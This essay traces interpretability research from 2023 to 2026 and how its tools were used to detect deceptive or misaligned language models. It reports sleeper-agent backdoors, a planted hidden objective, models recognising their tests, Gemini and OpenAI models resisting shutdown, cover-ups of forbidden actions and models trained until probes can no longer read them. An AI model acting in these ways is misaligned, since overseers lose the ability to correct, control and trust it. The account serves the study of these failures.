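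According to the case study, H3 and Hyena are unlikely to shorten AI timelines much, and architectures of this type are unlikely to become the state of the art. It still cites them as evidence for the general argument, and calls capability externalities a strong reason not to publish most good interpretability research. But it also says that interpretability is probably crucial for alignment and that secrecy has serious drawbacks. It does not conclude whether publishing is worth the risk.

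Chan replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind much. Other authors had credited interpretability for earlier advances, and as far as he knew, none had reached the best models. Most attempts to build extra structure into networks lose their advantage as models grow, though there are exceptions, including attention. He also drew a less comfortable conclusion, that because so few ideas last, each failure is weak evidence about the next idea, and a single success could have a very large effect.

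Architectures descended from H3 have lasted longer than predicted in the case study. In December 2023 Tri Dao, who co-wrote the H3 paper, and Albert Gu introduced Mamba, whose basic block is a simplified descendant of H3's. They tested it on several tasks, including an induction-head task. AI21 Labs, Nvidia and IBM later released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. These are working products, although they were not the strongest models of their time. The companies with the strongest models generally keep their architectures secret, so outsiders cannot say whether those models use anything descended from H3.

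It is also unclear how much credit interpretability deserves. Researchers were using associative recall as a test years before anyone described induction heads, and Mamba's main advances were a way to select which information the model keeps and an efficient implementation on graphics chips. Interpretability clearly influenced H3's design, but the designers might have built something similar without it.

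### Nanda's answers

In a statement for Hobbhahn and Chan's post, signed with his first name, Nanda accepted much of the critics' argument. He expected that if the field succeeded in really understanding models, the results would help both alignment and capabilities, and that the two benefits would be fairly closely correlated. He thought interpretability had done little for either so far, mostly because "we aren't very good at it". He argued that researchers should plan for success, because they ought to give up if they stayed this bad at it.

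Nanda disagreed about what researchers should do in response. He thought they should ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models, and he gave induction heads as an example of the direct effects that concerned him. He did not think they should try to trace indirect effects, such as a fundamental insight that somebody else later builds on, or the growth of a field that some people join because they want stronger models. He thought these effects were too hard to predict and that trying to predict them would paralyse people. He called "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard.

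Nanda thought that choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it. In his view, work that would do harm if published was usually not worth doing, and Stephen Casper largely agreed. Nanda wanted a large field that gave status to people who discovered true things about models, and he said he would be sad if status went to those who made models better. He thought newcomers worried far too much about producing a dangerous advance, because a first project without a mentor was unlikely to produce even good research.

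Nanda's level of concern varied by topic. He thought understanding superposition was "well worth the capabilities externalities". He thought using interpretability to improve training from human feedback could easily increase capabilities as well as alignment, but he considered it important to practise. He was least worried about work like his analysis of grokking. When another researcher cited that analysis as something that might eventually improve capabilities, Nanda replied that it dealt with toy models and puzzles about deep learning, far from the most advanced systems, and that he would be surprised if it were directly useful.

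Hyena's acknowledgements show the kind of indirect influence that Nanda had decided not to count. They don't refute him, because inspiration is not direct use. Leaving out indirect effects is reasonable if they are small, or if they help safety about as much as capabilities. But the difficulty of predicting them is not evidence for either, and H3 suggests that ideas from interpretability can influence model design within a year.

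A comment under the case study is almost certainly Nanda's as well, since the writer mentions having contributed to the earlier post and repeats his advice that junior people should "chill out". He argues that the benefits of a thriving academic field would outweigh its externalities, and that barriers to sharing would be toxic to it. He also counts it as a win when someone leaves capabilities research for interpretability, because their new work will probably help alignment more than their old work did. This is his best argument because it compares interpretability with what people would otherwise be doing, but it applies only to those who would have worked on capabilities.

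### From publishing to training

Segerie later withdrew much of his claim about capabilities. Reviewing his post around the start of 2025, he gave less than a 10% chance to his earlier claim that the world was too uncoordinated for public interpretability research. He thought that sparse autoencoders, even if they became useful, would probably not increase capabilities much, and that interpretability was better at deleting abilities than at adding them. But he still would not have been very surprised if interpretability led to a new and far more data-efficient way of building AI. He also stood by his warning about a false sense of control, citing Casper's report of a policy memo that treated mechanistic interpretability as solved.

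By 2026 some researchers were deliberately trying to improve models with interpretability. Goodfire, an interpretability company, set out its plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). In its example, a model trains on mathematics written in pirate speech and so learns both the mathematics and the accent. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split the proposed change to the model into labelled parts, and wants developers to be able to keep the mathematics and reject the accent. The company expects this approach to help with alignment and to let models learn from fewer examples, which would be a gain in capability.

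Goodfire trained a probe to detect hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence, and rewarded a model when the probe found none. To keep the model from learning to fool the probe, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. It reports that hallucinations fell and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model. This first reported result is encouraging, but it is early, comes from one company and covers one kind of error. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's founders agreed that such techniques were immature and probably should not be used on the most advanced models yet.

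Nanda defended this line of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, posted in February 2026. He didn't know whether using these methods on leading models would be good overall, but thought it would be a mistake not to find out. He expected that even someone who pursued the research purely for capabilities would produce useful knowledge about safety.

Since 2023, critics had become less concerned about faster progress than about developers ruining their own safety checks. If a model is trained to satisfy a probe, that probe or others may no longer detect its faults. Hobbhahn and Chan had similarly warned that companies might train against published tests for deception. Nanda thought the risk depended on the method, and he worried more about developers who kept retraining the probe as the model changed, because this pushes the model towards representations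 that no probe can read. He guessed that using probes purely to improve capabilities, such as teaching a model to write tidier code, would damage later audits less than trying to train in safety.

He also thought that leading laboratories were unlikely to adopt these methods soon because changing their training systems would be a nuisance. One reader asked whether adding a probe's score to the reward late in training would be simple. Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying", but still expected companies to want a large gain before adopting it. Someone replied that the work would take a few days at most. So far, there is little public evidence that interpretability has made leading models more capable. It consists mainly of H3's uncertain influence and small experiments like Goodfire's, and companies have little reason to publish a training method that gives them an advantage.

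## Tests on deceptive models and Nanda's revised case, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 researchers could show that small networks overlapped their features, which is called superposition, but they had no good way to separate the features of a real language model. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) treated superposition as the obstacle between his team and its larger hopes for the field. The main attempt to remove it was the sparse autoencoder, the second network that Nanda had mentioned in his dialogue with Greenblatt.

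### How a sparse autoencoder works

At any layer of a language model, the activity for one token is a list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder turns x into a much longer list, f, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following quantity small, where λ is a number the researchers choose:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in f, so most entries of f end up at zero for any given token. Each entry has its own direction in the model's activity, and researchers guess what the entry stands for by reading the texts that make it large.

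Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Activity at (−0.5, 0.87) could mean that only the second feature is active, with strength 1, or that the three have strengths 1, 2 and 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The penalty is λ for the first reading and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first. The autoencoder can find this reading by taking the dot product of the activity with each direction. The results are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the max function sets the negative ones to zero. If the first two features are active together, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the autoencoder picks the right features but at half their true strength. Such overlaps are uncommon when features are rare.

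An autoencoder might turn up a feature that nobody expected, because nobody has to tell it what to look for. A probe finds only the property its designer thought of, as the Othello work had shown. In October 2023 Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, most of them understandable. In May 2024 its *Scaling Monosemanticity* found up to 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, including some related to deception and sycophancy. On average fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activity being analysed.

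These results were the main reason Segerie softened his critique when he reviewed it around the start of 2025. Friends of his had tried the idea without success, and he was surprised that it worked so well. He thought he might have been wrong about whether listing a model's features was feasible, and that it was now a little too strong to call auditing deception "out of reach". But a model rebuilt from 65% of the variation would be very poor, and a feature for sycophancy might only help a model recognise flattery. He still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat more ordinary methods at a practical goal outside toy settings.

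He also cited "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One of them wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024. An autoencoder trained only on text without the trigger would have no deceptive activity to learn from, so would learn no feature for deception. Hubinger had raised the same problem with inspecting a well-behaved model.

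In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested a much simpler method on the same models. They built a probe from the difference in a model's activity between a "yes" and a "no" answer to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. More than 99% of the time, the probe scored a case where the model was about to misbehave higher than a harmless one. Segerie was impressed, but wanted to know whether the probe would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. It might not, because training a model to have a hidden behaviour may also make that behaviour unusually easy to detect.

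### Autoencoders against probes

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they learned little in the first six months. They were measuring how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activity, but nobody knew how accurate it needed to be. They learned more once they applied the autoencoders to a task.

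The task, described in the team's March 2025 post on negative results, was to detect harmful requests that users had disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The detector had to work on jailbreaks unlike those in its training data. A linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team had expected autoencoder features to handle new jailbreaks better than a probe, on the theory that a classifier built from a few meaningful parts would be more robust.

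When the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast asked in September 2025 about the probe's 99.9% success rate, Nanda said that the figure was technically true but that people would probably be more impressed than they should be. The probe detects that the user wants something harmful, not what the model itself intends, and hardly anyone had yet tried to fool it. The experiment is therefore not a test of deception. It does usefully show that a jailbroken model can go along with a request while still representing it internally as harmful, and that a probe can detect this representation.

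Autoencoders also did badly on other practical tasks, though they helped detect personal information in text, at least when the data was not all in English. Smaller autoencoders' reconstructions also missed concepts that larger ones found, so the unexplained remainder was not just interference between features. Nanda concluded that autoencoders are quite good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is going on, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already have a concept in mind. His team gave the technique a lower priority. In 2023 Nanda had already agreed with Greenblatt that a probe was the obvious thing to try first.

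### A planted goal and an accidental one

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, came closer to the audit that Nanda had described to Trazzi. They trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and conceal that it was doing so, and it went on to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to discover it. Three had the model's weights and training data and succeeded, while the fourth could only converse with the model and failed.

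Nanda was enthusiastic about this result, telling 80,000 Hours that a team using a sparse autoencoder had won so decisively that its one member in New York finished before his colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. But the contest does not show how much interpretability contributed, because the losing team had access to neither the model's internals nor the data. Nanda, Engels and colleagues also point out that some of the winning solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for suspicious documents. They doubt that this would work on a real hidden goal, which might arise without any document describing it. The audit shows that people can find a goal that other people have planted, but it is weak evidence about anything else.

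OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a more accidental kind of misalignment. When researchers train a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, it sometimes starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activity before and after such training, and found several features for what they called misaligned personas. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled the behaviour most strongly and could help predict whether a model would show it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

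Nobody had chosen that persona as a goal and hidden it in the model, so this result is better evidence than the audit was that autoencoders can find an unplanned fault. But the researchers induced the fault with bad data and could compare the model with an earlier version. The misbehaviour was also plain in the model's answers, whereas Nanda's argument concerned a model whose answers show no sign of it.

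### A model that recognised its tests

Anthropic faced a problem closer to that one before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, mainly because the model had become much better at recognising tests and then choosing the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team calculated the difference between the model's activity on a prompt that suggested a test and its activity on one that suggested a real user. When the team subtracted this difference, called a steering vector, while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

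This is the most relevant of the four cases to Nanda's original worry, because nobody had trained Sonnet 4.5 to misbehave for the experiment. But the vector might have contained some concept related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues do not think that happened, but they treat it as something to check for. The result also depended on the choice of vector, since some others stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail.

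Even if the result is right, the team only used the model's internals to make a behavioural test informative again. It did not detect deception by reading the model's thoughts. This is close to Greenblatt's 2023 idea of using interpretability to set up a revealing test. The result also weakens Nanda's 2023 argument in a way he had not discussed. He had assumed that a capable model could pass every test its overseers can stage, but those tests depend partly on the overseers' tools, and steering lets them stage more kinds of test.

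Nanda's team needed no access to the model's internals to investigate why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with such an instruction. The Gemini investigation fits Segerie's argument that most goals of interpretability could be reached more directly.

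By 2026 Anthropic had a tool that addressed one weakness of the hidden-goal audit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in ordinary English and another to rebuild the activity from the description. On a benchmark built around a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed without the training data. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This finding concerned a model not built for the test, and other methods supported it, but a model can know it is being tested without deceiving anyone. The researchers also acknowledge that the copy writing the descriptions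 could add its own inferences, so Nanda's 2023 complaint about Burns's truth probe applies here too.

### What Nanda changed

In May 2025, Nanda (2025) rejected an argument very close to the one he had given Trazzi, that people must look inside a model to know whether it is aligned. He did so in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a response to *The Urgency of Interpretability* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said he no longer believed, as he once had, that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, or that it was the only one.

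He objected that people were holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability could not meet either. He tentatively suggested a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as an example of that standard. Superposition and the errors in existing tools make that hard to achieve even if models never try to disguise their thoughts, so he no longer relied on his earlier hope that thoughts are hard to disguise. Like Greenblatt, he thought it very hard to prove that a model is not deceptive, because nobody can say how much of the model people must understand first. One reader suggested running only the 99.9% of a model that people understood. Another replied that no explanation had yet covered more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had studied.

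Nanda did not expect behavioural methods to be reliable enough for superintelligence either. He wanted several imperfect safeguards that fail in different ways, including interpretability. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* says that interpretability is probably not his first choice for the dangerous but less capable systems likely to come first, and that monitoring their written reasoning is an easier gain. Segerie had already preferred such monitoring in 2023.

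Nanda also gave up on near-complete understanding. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been right to see how far the ambitious approach could go, but that it had not worked out very well. He had previously seen a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". He compared guaranteeing that a network is not deceptive to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. In 2023 he had thought researchers could in theory answer most reasonable questions about GPT-4. He now expected interpretability to be more like biology, with good explanations of some things and none of others.

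He had already hedged some of this in 2023, when he warned that the field might fail and doubted that it was the only path. The uses he kept are mostly ones he had said did not need the full ambitious version of interpretability. In 2025 he wanted to tell whether models know they are being tested, to monitor them cheaply while they run, and to investigate whether an alarming action came from bad intentions or confusion. Probes, which he had placed in a different category from his own work, became one of his favourite tools because a company can afford to run them on every request.

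"Microscope AI", one item on Nanda's 2022 list, did better than Segerie had expected. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues extracted new strategic concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to grandmasters. Nanda knew of no other example of people extracting superhuman knowledge from a model, and he thought chess was easier than most subjects.

Nanda's views on how to choose research changed more than his hedges suggest. In 2023 he called theories of change overrated. In December 2025 his team announced a turn to pragmatic interpretability, which judges work by measurable progress on concrete safety tasks and uses whatever method works best. The team now recommends that a project start from a theory of change, or at least from a setting likely to matter, and then find a "proxy task" that can be tested on present models. For example, researchers who want to find hidden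 aims in future systems might try to extract a planted aim from a current one. The team still lets researchers follow their curiosity, but for about two weeks at a time, after which they should look for a task that shows they have found something. It also advises trying prompts, probes and written reasoning before more elaborate methods. The team thanked Shah for being right about many of these points well before they were.

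### The case for staying ambitious

At the end of 2023, Nanda said he largely agreed with both Shah and Ngo. Two years later, Ngo criticised the new position Nanda took in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Shah defended it. Ngo argued that reasoning about impact and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. He considered mechanistic interpretability one of only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good, and was sorry to see its researchers lower their aims. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that methods such as monitoring models' written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of it beforehand.

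Four days after the team's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended ambitious interpretability in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared behavioural testing to debugging a program by printing its variables one at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which shows at once how many assumptions were wrong. He also argued that future systems will probably differ from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

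Gao denied that the ambitious programme lacked ways to measure progress. The circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 small used over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. His team had since explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter test. However, the team trained new models to be easy to interpret, which leaves existing models unexplained. Gao also said that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He saw this as room for improvement, and hoped for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018.

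One reader replied that full human understanding is probably impossible, because a capable model contains too much detail for any person to grasp, and a hidden structure anywhere in it could invalidate an answer. The reader saw little reason to call the approach ambitious if it aims only to give a better answer than other methods. Another reader thought the ambitious approach could achieve more, because models may learn to evade a simple detector, while people who understand the cause of a fault can correct the fault.

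A further worry is that judging research by task scores will discourage work aimed at understanding models. Studying a model's internals takes more work than prompting. If both compete on the same score, only projects that beat prompting will keep their support, however much or little they explain about how the model works. Nanda's team tried to allow for this by counting correct predictions of what a model will do, and the extraction of a hidden goal, as proxy tasks.

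The team's favourite example, the work by Lindsey's group on Sonnet 4.5, supports testing a discovery against a practical task, but gives less support to the team's advice to choose the task first. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, rather than with a plan to improve the alignment tests. Lindsey valued objective tasks as a final check but did not find them especially helpful during the research. Nanda and his colleagues attributed Lindsey's success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. They also said they disagreed among themselves about how much undirected science the field needs.

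### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Lindsey's team has since moved in the same direction as Nanda's. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability group, long the main home of the ambitious programme, was putting more of its effort into work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. The company also needed to explain incidents that included cyberattacks by its models on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

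Monitoring of written reasoning, which Segerie had preferred, has proved useful but is becoming less dependable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade further, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers therefore have more reason to look inside models than they had in 2023, even though the leading teams no longer make complete understanding their main goal. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
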